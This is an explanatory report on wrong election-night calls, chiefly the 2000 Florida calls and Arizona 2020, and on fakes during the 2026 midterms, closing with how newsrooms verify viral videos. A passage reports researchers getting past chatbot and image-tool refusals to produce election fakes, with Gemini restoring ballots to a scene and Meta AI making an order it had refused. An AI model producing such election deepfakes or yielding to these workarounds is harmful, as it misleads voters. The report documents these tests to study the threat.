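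VNS put the faulty Volusia total into its system at 2:08 a.m. By then the county had known for more than three hours that something was wrong, and had known for 44 minutes which precinct the error came from. VNS's software flagged suspicious entries, and a manager was supposed to approve any drop of 10,000 votes, but nobody stopped this entry, which cut Gore's total in the county by 10,467. Bush's lead on the VNS screens rose from 29,386 at 2:05 to 51,433 at 2:10.

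The screens also showed only 179,713 votes left to count, when there were about 359,000. Savaglio explained that the calculation assumed every precinct was the same size. If 97% of precincts have reported 5.6 million votes (roughly Florida's position at that hour), this method estimates that the other 3% hold about 173,000. But the remaining votes were largely in big urban counties, including Broward and Palm Beach. Boccardi said turnout was also higher than VNS had forecast, and both explanations may be true.

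The screen put the share that Gore needed at 63% of what was left. Leaving out minor candidates, it comes to 64%, and the same arithmetic shows how much each error mattered:

| What the screen would have shown | Bush's lead | Votes left | Share Gore needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it was at 2:10 a.m. | 51,433 | 179,713 | 64% |
| With only the Volusia error corrected | About 32,000 | 179,713 | 59% |
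| With only the outstanding vote corrected | 51,433 | About 359,000 | 57% |
| With both corrected | About 32,000 | About 359,000 | 54% |

Gore went on to win about 54% of those ballots, judging by how far the lead then fell. Warren Mitofsky, who had invented the exit poll and ran the decision desk that CBS and CNN shared, told Meyer, "You can't make up 50,000 out of 180,000." That was a fair reading of the numbers on the screen, but Mitofsky told Shepard that the desk would not have made the call if it had known that 360,000 votes were outstanding.

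Fox News called the state and the presidency for Bush at 2:16 a.m. John Ellis, who headed its decision desk, was Bush's first cousin and spoke to the Bush brothers that night, which aroused suspicion. But the other three members of the desk also had to agree, and a news executive had the final say. Neither the House committee's investigators nor CNN's panel found any deliberate bias. At NBC, Sheldon Gawiser was on the phone to Murray Edelman, the editorial director of VNS, asking why the network shouldn't make the call. Gawiser told Shepard that the decision came "when he couldn't give me any reason not to call the election". That reverses the burden of proof, because a desk should wait unless it has a reason to call a race. ABC was again the last to call, four minutes after Fox, and Achen had again said it was too soon.

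Others then acted on the networks' projections. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, Reuters filed a story at 2:31 a.m. saying that Bush had narrowly won. The Boston Globe had about 20,000 copies with a Bush headline on lorries or at the loading dock and had to recall them. Gore phoned Bush to concede and later retracted the concession.

### Why the AP held back

In the 2000 presidential race, the Associated Press called Florida for Gore at 7:53 p.m. and withdrew the call about two hours later. Boccardi admitted this to Congress and said the call relied on flawed VNS data and analysis. The AP did not join the early-morning call for Bush or call the presidency, and it now cites the race as one it did not call because the margin in Florida was too close.

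The AP had its own numbers for the second call. It had kept the network of vote count reporters it had built long before joining VNS, and in Florida these reporters were ahead of both VNS and the state's website. The AP's count had Bush's lead at 56,486 at 1:47 a.m. and 30,513 at 2:16, when Fox made its call. By 2:30 it was down to 19,000. Boccardi testified that the lead fell faster, to under 16,000 within about fifteen minutes of 2 a.m. In both accounts, the lead was collapsing on the AP's screens while it was growing on the networks'. The AP's count also included the Volusia error, according to Boccardi, but newer votes from other counties partly made up for it.

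The AP also had people who knew Florida. Will Lester, who had worked on its election coverage there for 11 years, looked at the numbers at about 2:30 and advised against a call because the late votes were in Broward and Palm Beach, two large Democratic counties. Editors around the country were phoning to ask why the AP had not declared a winner. At 2:37 the agency issued an urgent update warning of the narrow margin, and at 3:11 it told its members that the result was still uncertain. Bush led by about 6,000 votes then and by about 2,000 a few minutes later.

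The AP's separate count was clearly a great help, but it can't fully explain why the AP held back, since VNS had only the bad data and didn't call the state for Bush either. VNS had already been wrong once that evening, and Konner thought its staff were acutely aware of their errors. The AP's executive editor also wondered whether the agency was being too cautious because of the Gore call. Both organisations may have been more careful at 2 a.m. because of the mistake at 8 p.m., but the networks had made the same mistake and still called the state for Bush.

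### Arizona in 2020

Fox News called Arizona for Joe Biden at 11:20 p.m. Eastern on 3 November 2020, with roughly three-quarters of the expected vote counted. The AP followed at 2:51 a.m. ABC, CBS, CNN and NBC waited until 12 November. Biden's lead shrank from well over 100,000 votes to 10,457, or 0.3 points, as officials counted late mail ballots that favoured Donald Trump.

Fox's call was right, but critics, including the forecaster Nate Silver, argued that it was premature, and they have a good case. Trump finished less than a third of a point behind. If Fox's estimate of the remaining ballots had been as good as its confidence implied, the result should not have been so close. In Fox's defence, it claimed to know only the winner, not the margin, and it kept to its call for days under heavy pressure while the remaining ballots came in. One race isn't enough to tell whether Fox was skilful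 or lucky.

The Trump campaign demanded a retraction, and many Fox viewers were furious. Peter Baker of the New York Times reported in 2023 that Fox executives and presenters met in November 2020 to discuss the damage, and that some suggested considering viewers' likely reaction in future calls. Chris Stirewalt, the political editor who had defended the call on air, lost his job in January 2021. Networks usually worry about being slower than a rival, but here Fox came under commercial pressure for making a correct call.

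### Which causes hold up

| Case | Bad input data | Outstanding vote misjudged | Shared supplier | Pressure to be quick | Copying rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tribune, 1948 | Old polls | Most votes still uncounted | No | Press deadline | No sign |
| Israel, 1996 | Small exit-poll error | Soldiers' ballots | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Florida for Gore | Exit poll and past race | Absentee ballots | Yes | Yes | ABC, probably |
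| Florida for Bush | Volusia total | Half the true figure | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Arizona, 2020 | No sign | Late mail ballots | Only Fox and the AP | Some | No |

The only fault common to every case is misjudging the uncounted vote. Bad input data caused less trouble on its own. The false Duval total delayed a retraction but did not contribute to the Gore call, because the operator entered it more than an hour after the call. The Volusia total mattered because VNS had also estimated the outstanding vote at half its true size, so Gore appeared to have too few ballots left to catch up.

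Sharing a supplier removes the means of noticing an error, though it doesn't make one more likely. VNS could afford a bigger operation than any one network. It ran on about $35 million, and each network that joined the earlier pool expected to save $9 million over four years. Philip Meyer, who wrote the USA Today article, had warned in 1991 that sharing would hide errors. When the networks ran their own exit polls in 1988, they got different answers, which embarrassed them but reminded viewers how delicate exit polls were. In 2000 the networks were even less independent than they looked. CBS and CNN shared a decision desk, so the five networks' calls were based on four judgements of one set of data. ABC also believed on the night that the AP's count was feeding into the VNS models as a check, and found out later that it wasn't.

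Copying is harder to establish. Five networks made the same call within four minutes, but they had all seen the same screen at 2:10, and it pointed to Bush. Their analysts would have made the call at about the same time even without watching each other. Mitofsky insisted to Meyer that CBS and CNN would have made their call without anybody else's. The better evidence for copying is ABC's call for Gore. ABC's analysts had already advised against it, and the main thing that changed afterward was that every other network had made the call. David Westin, the president of ABC News, told the hearing that there is "a lot of competitive pressure" on a network when four others have named the next president.

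Konner, Risser and Wattenberg blamed speed above all, accusing the networks of having "staged a collective drag race on the crowded highway of democracy". The analysts denied that they had hurried, and the panel largely discounted this. ABC, though, projected a hundred or so races correctly that night under the same pressure. Competition probably does little harm when the evidence is clear, but it may be the deciding factor when a desk is hesitating. If so, the panel was right about ABC at 8:02 but gave speed too much weight in explaining the 2:16 call, when a patient analyst would also have found the numbers on the screen convincing.

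Too much trust in the system also contributed. Statisticians from the Research Triangle Institute, whom VNS hired, reported that its screens sometimes understated the uncertainty and that 49% of the voters its interviewers approached had not taken part. Next TV's *Coulda, shoulda* quoted Kathleen Hall Jamieson, an outside member of the CBS review, who considered overconfidence the underlying problem. A record of six errors in 2,000 races could encourage such confidence, but most of those races were not close enough to test the method.

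### What the networks changed

All the executives at the hearing promised not to call a state until every poll in it had closed. The rule addresses an old complaint that early calls discourage people from voting. Florida's western Panhandle was still voting when most of the networks called the state for Gore. But the rule doesn't make calls more accurate. ABC made its television call after the last polls had closed and was just as wrong, and the VNS figures still showed a solid Gore lead at 8:40.

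ABC and CBS drew opposite lessons about whether to isolate their analysts. ABC decided to insulate its decision desk from rivals' reports, and Shepard reports that it banned televisions from the room. *CBS News Coverage of Election Night 2000* (Mason, Frankovic and Jamieson, 2001), the CBS review, proposed moving the desk from an office three floors away into the studio, where analysts would hear what reporters were learning, under a senior manager who could resist pressure to follow a competitor. In *Election Night*, a summary of the 87-page review, CBS News accepted final responsibility for the calls even though the data came from VNS. Isolation might have kept ABC from making the Gore call, but an isolated desk at CBS would have missed any warning from reporters in Volusia about the false total.

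CNN decided not to call any state where the candidates were less than one percentage point apart, even if all the ballots were supposedly in. Its chairman, Tom Johnson, said the new rules would have prevented both Florida calls. The one-point limit would barely have stopped the second, since Bush's lead of 51,433 votes was about 0.9% of the votes counted. It would have allowed a call at 1:30 a.m., when the lead was about 60,000. CNN also promised to pay for a second source of data in close states, and CBS told its analysts to compare VNS figures with the AP's and with the states' own websites. These two proposals were probably the most useful. In 2000, none of the networks had subscribed to the AP's special election wire, which updated its totals up to 12 times an hour. Joe Lenski, Mitofsky's partner, told Shepard that they went to Yahoo at 3 a.m. to look for the AP's numbers.

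The networks soon lost their second source. VNS rebuilt its computer system, but the new system failed to deliver usable exit polls on the night of the 2002 midterms. VNS closed in January 2003, and the networks took the AP's count instead. By 2004 they were again relying on one supplier, though a better one, as they did in 2026.

The best early test of the other reforms came in 2004, when the exit polls again overstated the Democratic vote and afternoon leaks suggested that John Kerry was winning. AJR reported that critics praised the networks for holding back. No network gave Kerry a state he lost. Fox and NBC called Ohio for Bush soon after midnight, while ABC, CBS and CNN waited until the next day. There was a similar split over Arizona in 2020, when four networks took nine days to match Fox's call. The desks seem less inclined to follow each other than they were in 2000, although Fox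 also had different data from the others in 2020, which could help explain that split.

Desks have made wrong calls since then. In 2018 the AP and several networks called California's 21st Congressional District for the Republican, David Valadao, then retracted the call when late mail ballots gave the Democrat, T. J. Cox, a win by 862 votes. As in earlier errors, they had misjudged the ballots still to come. The absence of another mistake like Florida's is also weaker evidence than it seems that the reforms worked. At the old rate of six errors in 2,000 races, a desk that calls 100 races a night would make about one mistake every three elections, mostly in contests that few people remember. Several presidential nights in a row could easily pass without a mistake even if nothing had been reformed.

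### Where a false input could enter

In these cases, a strike, a faulty memory card and a crude formula led the desks to believe false figures that nobody had forged. The cases still show where a deliberate falsehood would have had the most effect.

Early in the evening, analysts rely heavily on a few numbers. Returns that VNS's reporters phoned in from about a dozen precincts persuaded experienced analysts that Gore's exit-poll lead was real. An impostor who knew which precincts those were could have persuaded them with a few false reports by phone. Desks now have far more data at that hour, but they still have less to check a state's first returns against than later ones.

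In Volusia, a false total got past checks meant to stop it. The entry looked wrong, and the rules required a manager to approve it. County election staff had already found the bad precinct and could have given the right answer. VNS had reporters at county offices, but the warning didn't reach the people making the calls. The AP's staff also noticed that something was wrong but didn't tell VNS because they couldn't say how large the error was. Someone who posted a fake county results page today would be relying on the same delay between a county finding an error and a decision desk learning about it.

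A fake race call might not need to deceive a decision desk. Desks can ignore their rivals' calls, but candidates, newspaper editors and voters generally don't. In 2000, real network anchors announced that Bush had won. Within the hour, the announcement had led to a wire story, printed front pages and a concession from Gore, who was about to draw level in the count. A convincing fake of such an announcement would be aimed at the same people.

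## What election-night fakes have looked like

There is no record so far of anyone flooding an election night with convincing AI-generated video. The fakes that reporters and fact-checkers have documented are simpler, and most appeared before the polls closed or after the main result was clear. They still show what people try to fake, how far the fakes spread and how long corrections take.

### Three cases before 2026

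On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a recording spread on social media in which the liberal party leader Michal Šimečka and a newspaper journalist, Monika Tódová, seemed to discuss rigging the vote, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both immediately said it was fake, and AFP's fact-checkers found signs that it was made with AI. Slovakia bans campaigning in the two days before a vote, which made the recording harder to answer. Nobody has established who made it.

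Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's Smer by 18% to 23%. The evidence that a deepfake decided the result is weak, though people often cite this as the first election where one did. Two exit polls on the night had put Šimečka's party ahead, but the recording doesn't explain the gap between those polls and the count. Exit polls question people who have already voted, and these voters had had two days to hear the recording, so any votes it changed would have shown up in both. Smer had also led most opinion polls for months.

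On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, somewhere between 5,000 and 25,000 people got a phone call in a voice like Joe Biden's, telling Democrats to save their vote for November. The state's attorney general said the next day that the voice appeared to be artificial. About a month later, the public learned that Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, had paid a magician $150 to clone the voice. Kramer claimed he did it as a warning about AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. Biden won the primary easily on write-in votes. The correction went out through the news rather than by phone, and nobody knows how many people heard only the call.

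The best-known fake of the 2024 general election was a staged video that used props and no AI. It spread on X on 24 October and appeared to show someone sorting mail ballots from Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up those for Donald Trump and keeping those for Kamala Harris. The county's election board said the same day that the envelopes and other materials were not genuine. The next day the FBI and two other federal agencies blamed Russian influence actors. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian network that specialises in staged videos and imitation news reports. The network probably reappeared in 2026.

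### Invented calls, maps and statements

At 6:57 a.m. Eastern on Election Day 2026, an X account posted that Fox News had become the first network to call Georgia's Senate race, naming Stacey Abrams the winner. Georgia's polls would not close for another 12 hours. Abrams, a Democrat who has twice run for governor, was not on the ballot. The account describes itself as satire. Fox denied the call the same day, according to Lead Stories' *Fox News Did NOT Call Georgia Senate Race For Stacey Abrams* (2026).

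Anyone who follows Georgia politics would have spotted this fake because it had the wrong name and came too early in the day. A forger could have fixed both mistakes by naming Jon Ossoff, the Democrat who was running, and waiting until the evening. A believable call can mislead even a candidate, as in 2000, when Al Gore phoned George W. Bush to concede after television networks prematurely called Florida for Bush.

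A false map takes even less work to make. On 4 November a Facebook user posted one that gave the Democrats 64 Senate seats, and said in the caption that the correct maps were in the comments. The AP then had the Democrats at 54 seats and the Republicans at 44, with Alaska and Mississippi undecided, so the Democrats could reach at most 56, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE 2026 Map Shows Democrats Won 64 Senate Seats* (2026). The map exaggerated a real Democratic win and probably fooled mainly people who were pleased by the result.

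The fake closest in time to the hours after polls closed was a statement attributed to Ken Paxton, the Republican who lost the Texas Senate race to James Talarico. In it Paxton "cannot accept that the result tonight was free or fair" and asks Congress and the president to act. The statement misspells "necessary" and gets "its" wrong. Paxton had actually conceded and congratulated Talarico in a speech in Dallas, according to Lead Stories' *Ken Paxton Did NOT Release Statement Saying He 'Cannot Accept' His Defeat* (2026). The X user whose post Lead Stories examined had added "I agree!" and tagged Trump, which suggests that the user believed the statement rather than forged it. The statement was plausible because experts had predicted that some losing candidates would call the election rigged, and people who expected that from Paxton had no particular reason to look for his speech.

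Trump's posts on Truth Social, his own social network, are just as easy to imitate because their style is so familiar. Newsroom America's *Lead Stories Flags AI-Generated Fake TV News Clips and Fabricated Trump Post* (2026) describes an invented post, circulated before the election, in which Trump declared victory in the midterms and called counting ballots a waste of time. The day after the vote, an X account whose profile suggests it posts jokes shared another, in which Trump punishes voters by cancelling stimulus checks and cheaper petrol. Lead Stories' *Trump Did NOT Post 'Enemy Of The Greatest President' Message* (2026) found no trace of it on Trump's account or in an independent archive of his posts. The public archive makes such fakes easier to check, but a county clerk or a losing House candidate doesn't have one.

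### Local newsreaders with synthetic voices

The clearest uses of AI came in the last week of October. One clip seemed to show WOIO, a Cleveland television station, reporting that four former staffers had accused Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio, of sexual assault. It opened with real footage from 21 October of a WOIO presenter saying "Also breaking now, we are learning more about the…". The real report went on to discuss an attack ad in the race for governor, but the fake switched to the invented allegations, read by a voice that a detection tool rated 88.4% likely to be AI-generated. Lead Stories' *FAKE Cleveland 19 Report* (2026) noted that the time and temperature in the corner of the screen also matched.

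A second video, against Talarico, showed a supposed former student confessing to camera. Hany Farid, a Dartmouth professor who analyses deepfakes, thought AI had probably generated it, but called the Brown clip a "fairly low-tech fake". Both judgements come from an AP report published by MPR News, *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). The AP also reached a former Brown intern whose picture was used in the Brown clip, and she said the claims attributed to her were "completely made up". Using real people makes such a fake more convincing, but it also lets reporters check the claims with them.

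On 28 October an X account posted a similar clip in the style of WABI, a station in Maine. It reported that Troy Jackson, a logger and the Democratic candidate for the Senate there, had threatened to cut staff in half with an axe. The station's general manager said that WABI had not made the clip and that the voice seemed synthetic. The detector also rated the speech as likely to be synthetic, at 99.1%, but gave the pictures only 12.3%, which would fit a synthetic voice laid over ordinary footage, as in Cleveland. Lead Stories' *FAKE WABI-TV 5 Video Falsely Claims Troy Jackson Threatened To Cut Staff* (2026) did not identify who was behind it.

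The Cleveland and Talarico videos were probably Russian, though the evidence is circumstantial. NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, attributed the Cleveland clip to the Storm-1516 network based on its format and how it spread. Darren Linvill, a media forensics expert at Clemson University, found that accounts sharing the new videos had earlier shared the network's material. *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (Bond, 2026) also reported that researchers saw Kremlin-backed groups returning to tactics from earlier elections. Russia's embassy did not respond to the AP and has previously denied interfering.

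In 2024, federal agencies publicly blamed Russia for the Bucks County video within a day. In 2026, the AP asked one of them, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, about the new videos and got no reply. The attribution of those videos came from a company, a university and an anonymous research group called the Gnida Project.

### Real faults with false explanations

When polls opened in Westchester County, north of New York City, a programming fault stopped scanners from accepting paper ballots. Poll workers told voters to put their ballots in bags for later processing, and a judge allowed officials to move thousands of them to a secure warehouse, which delayed the count until at least Wednesday. Social media posts presented this as a Democratic plot to stop Republicans from voting on Election Day. Mike Lawler, the Republican congressman whose seat was at stake, told reporters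 there were "no shenanigans", according to AP's *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026).

Lawler was the best possible witness because no one had more to lose if the story had been true. But Lawler's denial didn't change the facts that fed the rumour. The machines had failed, officials were moving ballots in bags and the count was late, so someone could have illustrated the false story using only genuine photographs.

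Other midterm rumours began in the same way. AP's *Misinformation about voting spreads just before Election Day* (2026) reported that early voters had complained of touchscreens changing their choices from Democrats to Republicans, which officials blamed almost entirely on mistaken taps or screens that needed recalibrating. On 4 November, a post claimed that a Texan who had died in 2010 was still on the voter roll, because his grandson had received a text reminding him to vote. The text was real, but fact-checkers who searched Harris County's register found that it was meant for a living man of the same name, in his forties, and had gone to the wrong phone. The AP's typing error in Nevada, described earlier, is a similar case.

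Lead Stories' *NO Evidence There Was A Signal Connected To A Foreign Wi-Fi Device* (2026) found nothing to support a story about a vote tabulator in Michigan. Lead Stories' *NO Evidence Texas Opened Major Investigation Into 30,000 Cases Of Voter Fraud* (2026) found no announcement of such an investigation.

### False texts to voters

In Fulton County, Georgia, which includes most of Atlanta, some voters reported texts saying their polling place had changed. The county had not sent the texts. Officials urged people to verify their polling place, according to *Here We Go Again* (Charles, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall. Election watchdogs told the AP they didn't know who had sent the texts or whether the senders meant to deceive anyone.

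Deception is an obvious suspicion because a wrong address can keep someone from voting, but the texts could also have been a mistake. Campaigns and volunteer groups send millions of reminders from lists that contain errors, as the misdirected text in Texas shows. The public learned about the Fulton texts only because recipients complained. As with the New Hampshire calls, there is no public post to show how many people got one, or to let fact-checkers find out without being told.

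### Satire that lost its label

The most shared Election Day fake with a known share count was a story that the FBI had raided a storage warehouse in Houston and found more than 20,000 fraudulent ballots, all marked for Democrats. It came from a page named Jonathan Gregory, whose Facebook profile has the label "comedian" and a birth date of 1 April, but not all of the creator's accounts carry a comedy disclaimer. The story contains no joke and reads like a short news report, with a dateline and a call for investigators to follow every lead. Lead Stories' *FBI Did NOT Find More Than 20,000 Fraudulent Ballots in Houston* (2026) reports that the FBI said the same day that "no election-related operation occurred".

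Details visible in the pictures showed that the story was false. CCTV News's *美中期选举传言频现 多条被证伪* (2026), a roundup of midterm rumours by China's state broadcaster, quotes American television journalists who pointed out that the FBI vehicle bore the name of the Atlanta office and that the ballots came from San Francisco. They said users had reposted the story nearly 10,000 times.

Other pages with the same "comedian" label produced similar stories. Before the vote, one story claimed that Pennsylvania officials had ordered workers to destroy Trump ballots in 2020, and it spread to other platforms without the disclaimer. On 9 November, Lead Stories' *FBI, DHS Did NOT Seize Voting Machines In Texas And Arizona* (2026) traced a post-election version to a creator the site had checked several times before. These stories barely qualify as satire. The label protects the page's owner, but it is lost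 when someone copies the text or takes a screenshot.

### How much of it was AI

The number in an X post's web address encodes when it was posted, and Lead Stories used these numbers to identify the first account to share the Cleveland clip. The same method gives the exact times in the table. The delays marked "at least" come from timestamps on the web pages that Lead Stories saved as evidence, since it can't have published a check before saving its evidence. These delays are for one fact-checker only, so somebody else may have replied sooner.

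| Fake | Posted (Eastern) | Maker | Known reach | Time to a check | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland news clip | 26 Oct, 2:58 p.m. | Probably Storm-1516 | Copies with hundreds of shares | About 3 hours | Voice |
| Talarico "confession" | By 27 Oct | Probably Storm-1516 | Copies with hundreds of shares | By 28 Oct | Probably all of it |
| WABI news clip | 28 Oct, 1:56 p.m. | Unknown | Unknown | At least 23 hours | Voice |
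| Fulton County texts | By 3 Nov | Unknown | "Some voters" | Same day | None reported |
| Fox call for Abrams | 3 Nov, 6:57 a.m. | Satire account | Unknown | At least 8 hours | None reported |
| Houston ballots | 3 Nov, 7:45 a.m. | "Comedian" page | Nearly 10,000 reposts | At least 4½ hours | Apparently reused photos |
| Paxton statement | 4 Nov, 12:26 a.m. | Unknown | Unknown | At least 13½ hours | None reported |
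| Trump "enemy" post | 4 Nov, 9:51 a.m. | Joke account | Unknown | At least 27 hours | None reported |
| 64-seat Senate map | 4 Nov | Unknown | Unknown | Next day | None reported |

Analysts found signs of AI in three of the nine, all from October. The ones posted on or after Election Day were text, an image of a broadcast or a social media post, a map, and a story with misleading photographs. Only the Paxton statement appeared while Americans were waiting for results, at 11:26 p.m. in Texas. The people behind the fakes marked "None reported" may still have used AI. A chatbot could have written the Houston story, for example, and there would be no way to tell from the text.

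The reach figures are too limited to conclude much from. They suggest that a text post with reused photos spread more widely than the AI videos, but X removed the first copies of the videos and suspended the accounts behind them, which may explain the difference.

AI was much more visible in paid advertising. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 advertisements made with AI and worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The project thought its count was "almost certainly" too low, because AI is hard to detect. The increase of more than 2,700 times reflects how rare such advertising was in 2024 more than how much deception there was in 2026. The count covers any use of AI, and CCTV News described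 the advertisements as using it to varying degrees.

Some campaigns used AI to show their opponents saying things they had not said. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, ran an AI-generated advertisement in which the sitting governor, Kathy Hochul, and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, tell viewers not to mention affordability. It carried Blakeman's name in a corner of the screen. In CBS News' *James Talarico says Ken Paxton is "lying to the people of Texas"* (2026), Talarico complained that an AI advertisement by Paxton did the same. Viewers can at least find out who paid for an advertisement, but the Texas race also had an AI video probably from Russia and a forged statement from an unidentified source.

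AI-written text is the hardest kind of fake to count. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped an attempt by Iranian operatives to place almost 100 fabricated news stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The operatives had used ChatGPT to write the stories and to invent seven reporters as their bylines. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Linvill as saying that the work seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish it. Ahmed doesn't connect the campaign to any particular American race. But the campaign did get past editors, which none of the midterm fakes in the table is known to have done.

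### What the fact-checkers' record leaves out

Most of the midterm cases above come from one organisation, Lead Stories, so they reflect what it chooses to check. It mostly checks posts already circulating on X and Facebook that it can settle with a phone call, an email or a search. This method works well for claims about the FBI or a television station, whose press offices answer enquiries, but not for a rumour about one polling place in a private WhatsApp group.

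Fact-checkers also can't list the fakes that nobody doubted. A well-made false statement from a minor candidate might pass for real and never be checked. OpenAI found the Iranian stories because it runs the tool that wrote them, but it can see only what its own users do. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a private computer, which leaves no such record.

*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports on sites of unknown origin that targeted important House races. ChatGPT drew on them in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. A reader who got the information from a chatbot might never have seen the site, and so would have had no reason to question the source.

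The share of AI fakes in the record, three in nine, could be too high, because viral AI clips attract attention from detection companies and researchers. It could also be too low, because it is nearly impossible to prove that a text was machine-written. A reliable estimate would require drawing a random sample of election posts from 3 November and checking them all, which nobody has done.

### Was the threat overstated?

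Experts expected a flood of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud in the 2024 election, which The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) described as "supposed to be the 'first AI election'". The most notorious ballot video that year was made with only props and a camera. In 2026 the tools were far better and cheaper, but the false stories about the count still relied on broken scanners, screenshots and old photographs.

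Sceptics can reasonably conclude that a shortage of convincing fakes never limited the spread of false stories. People who already believed that Democrats cheat needed only a caption to see cheating in Westchester. On this view, making fake video easier to produce adds little, because a false story's reach is limited by how many people want to believe it. The AI videos that researchers caught seem to have spread modestly, and Talarico won.

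That last point is weaker than it looks, since nobody knows how the vote would have gone without the video. The 2026 result was also lopsided, so an attacker had little reason to use good material on a race that was already decided.

The case that the threat is growing relies mainly on what the tools can do. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute that campaigns on voting rights, tested popular chatbots and image tools between February and August 2026. Six chatbots refused to endorse false election claims in text, but every image, video or audio tool tested made convincing fakes, including a person stuffing a drop box with ballots and a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. Refusals were often easy to get around. For example, when Runway, a video and image generator, replaced the ballots in one scene with ordinary mail, Google's Gemini put them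 back when asked.

When the team repeated its image tests in October, some safeguards had weakened and one had improved. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta's AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT had switched from occasional realistic fakes to cartoons. These tests show that people could make such material, but they don't measure how many did.

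So far, the record supports sceptics who doubt that AI fakes are especially persuasive. People can fake a broadcast or a candidate's statement without AI, and none of the AI fakes found in 2026 is known to have changed what people believed about a result. The record is much less reassuring about the volume of fakes. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who became a critic of the company, told Xinhua that people spreading disinformation can get around moderation because "you can just keep tweaking the post". If checkers are short of time, many different fakes could do harm even if each one is no more persuasive than a screenshot.

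The delays in the table suggest that fact-checkers are already short of time. Lead Stories took at least eight hours to publish its check of the Abrams call, which was a joke about someone who wasn't running. Fox would probably have denied a more believable version sooner, but a check that took as long, starting when Georgia's polls closed at 7 p.m., would have been published after 3 a.m.

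## Checking one video, recording or screenshot in minutes

Noticing the post, writing and editing probably accounted for much of the time Lead Stories took over the Abrams joke. On election night a newsroom has a narrower job than a fact-checker, because it only has to decide whether it can use an item and doesn't have to explain the decision.

Many of the items are eyewitness media, meaning pictures, video and audio that members of the public make and newsrooms find or receive. The big agencies check them in much the same way. Suppose that at 9:40 p.m. a 30-second video appears on X in which a worker at a county counting centre seems to feed ballots into a shredder. The county and the video are invented, and so are the times in the table, because the agencies' guides explain the steps but don't give times for them.

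| Step | Time for a practised checker (illustration) | What AI has weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Find the earliest copy | 2 to 10 minutes | An empty search no longer suggests real, new footage |
| Identify and contact the source | 5 minutes to ask, then anything up to never | A forger can invent a person, a voice and a second clip |
| Establish place and date | 10 minutes to over an hour | A real room can serve as the backdrop for an invented event |
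| Compare with known facts | 2 to 15 minutes | Fakes contain fewer careless mistakes |
| Ask the person or office shown | 5 minutes to several hours | A cloned voice can pose as the official |
| Record the verdict | 2 minutes | Nothing |

### The earliest copy and the person who made it

A checker first looks for older copies with a reverse image search, which takes a picture instead of words and returns pages with similar pictures. According to *How we work*, AFP's fact-checkers cut a video into thumbnails and search for several of them. They also flip an image back if they suspect someone has mirrored it. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, published a guide to the techniques of the investigative group Bellingcat. The guide also starts with reverse image search, mainly because it finds old footage with a new caption.

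That used to be the most common trick. The AP never ran one video of a helicopter going down in Ukraine because Fergus Bell, who led its checks of online video, remembered seeing it before. Bell told Silverman in *Creating a Verification Workflow* that it was an edited version of a video from Syria. Another widely shared clip, supposedly of a military strike, came from the video game Arma 2.

If the shredder video turns up in a post from 2020, the check is over in five minutes. If the search finds nothing, the checker learns less than before, because a clip with no earlier copy could now be AI-generated that evening rather than new footage of a real or staged event. It is still worth finding the first account to post it, since the account may have a history, as those that shared some of the October fakes did.

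The next job is to reach whoever filmed it. Reuters' *Leveraging User Generated Content for Success* describes how the agency did this when a video of a mudslide appeared online after a magnitude 7.6 earthquake in Ishikawa, Japan. Staff spoke to the person who had filmed it and got the original file. Its metadata, the details a phone writes into a file, included the location's coordinates. Because anyone can alter metadata, the staff also matched the buildings, trees, fencing and hills to Google Street View, and found the mudslide in satellite pictures from the following day.

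Social networks generally strip metadata and compress what people upload, so the copy on X would be little use for this. The checker would ask for the original, whatever the person filmed just before and after, and an explanation of how they came to be in the counting room. AI makes all of those easier to forge. A chatbot can write quick, plausible replies, and a video generator can supply a second angle. A full evening of ordinary pictures from one phone, all consistent with one another, is presumably still harder to fake, though it is getting easier. Often the uploader didn't film the video and doesn't know who did.

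Even after the AP confirms a source, it checks the content separately. "I want to confirm myself that what they are telling me is true," Bell said.

### Place, date and known facts

Poynter (2026), an American journalism institute, lists the usual tools for finding out where and when a clip was filmed. Google Earth Pro has old satellite pictures to compare with the terrain in the clip, Street View shows shopfronts and road markings, and SunCalc works out the time of day from the angle of the shadows. The BBC's verification staff also check dialects and weather records, according to GoTranscript's *BBC Explains How It Verifies Viral News Videos*.

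Most of these methods work poorly on election night because officials count ballots indoors and after dark, where there are no shadows and satellite images don't help. The checker has to work from signs, furniture, voting machines and press photographs of the same room. Some counties stream their counting rooms live, and there the checker can look at what the camera showed at the time.

A match between a video and the real room was once strong evidence that the video was authentic, because a forger would have needed to get into the building. Now a forger can give a generator a press photograph of the room and ask for a video that starts from it. A mismatch is still as strong evidence as it ever was. If the county's counting room has windows and the one in the video has none, the clip does not show what its caption claims.

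Comparison with known facts is the quickest step, and it is also better at exposing fakes than at confirming that something is real. The FBI vehicle in the Houston story carried the name of the Atlanta office, and Stacey Abrams was not on Georgia's ballot. For the shredder video, the checker would compare the ballots with the sample ballot that the county published before the election, looking at the layout, the list of races and the colour of the envelopes. This takes a few minutes if someone has already collected the samples, and much longer otherwise. A correct ballot proves very little because a forger can download the same sample.

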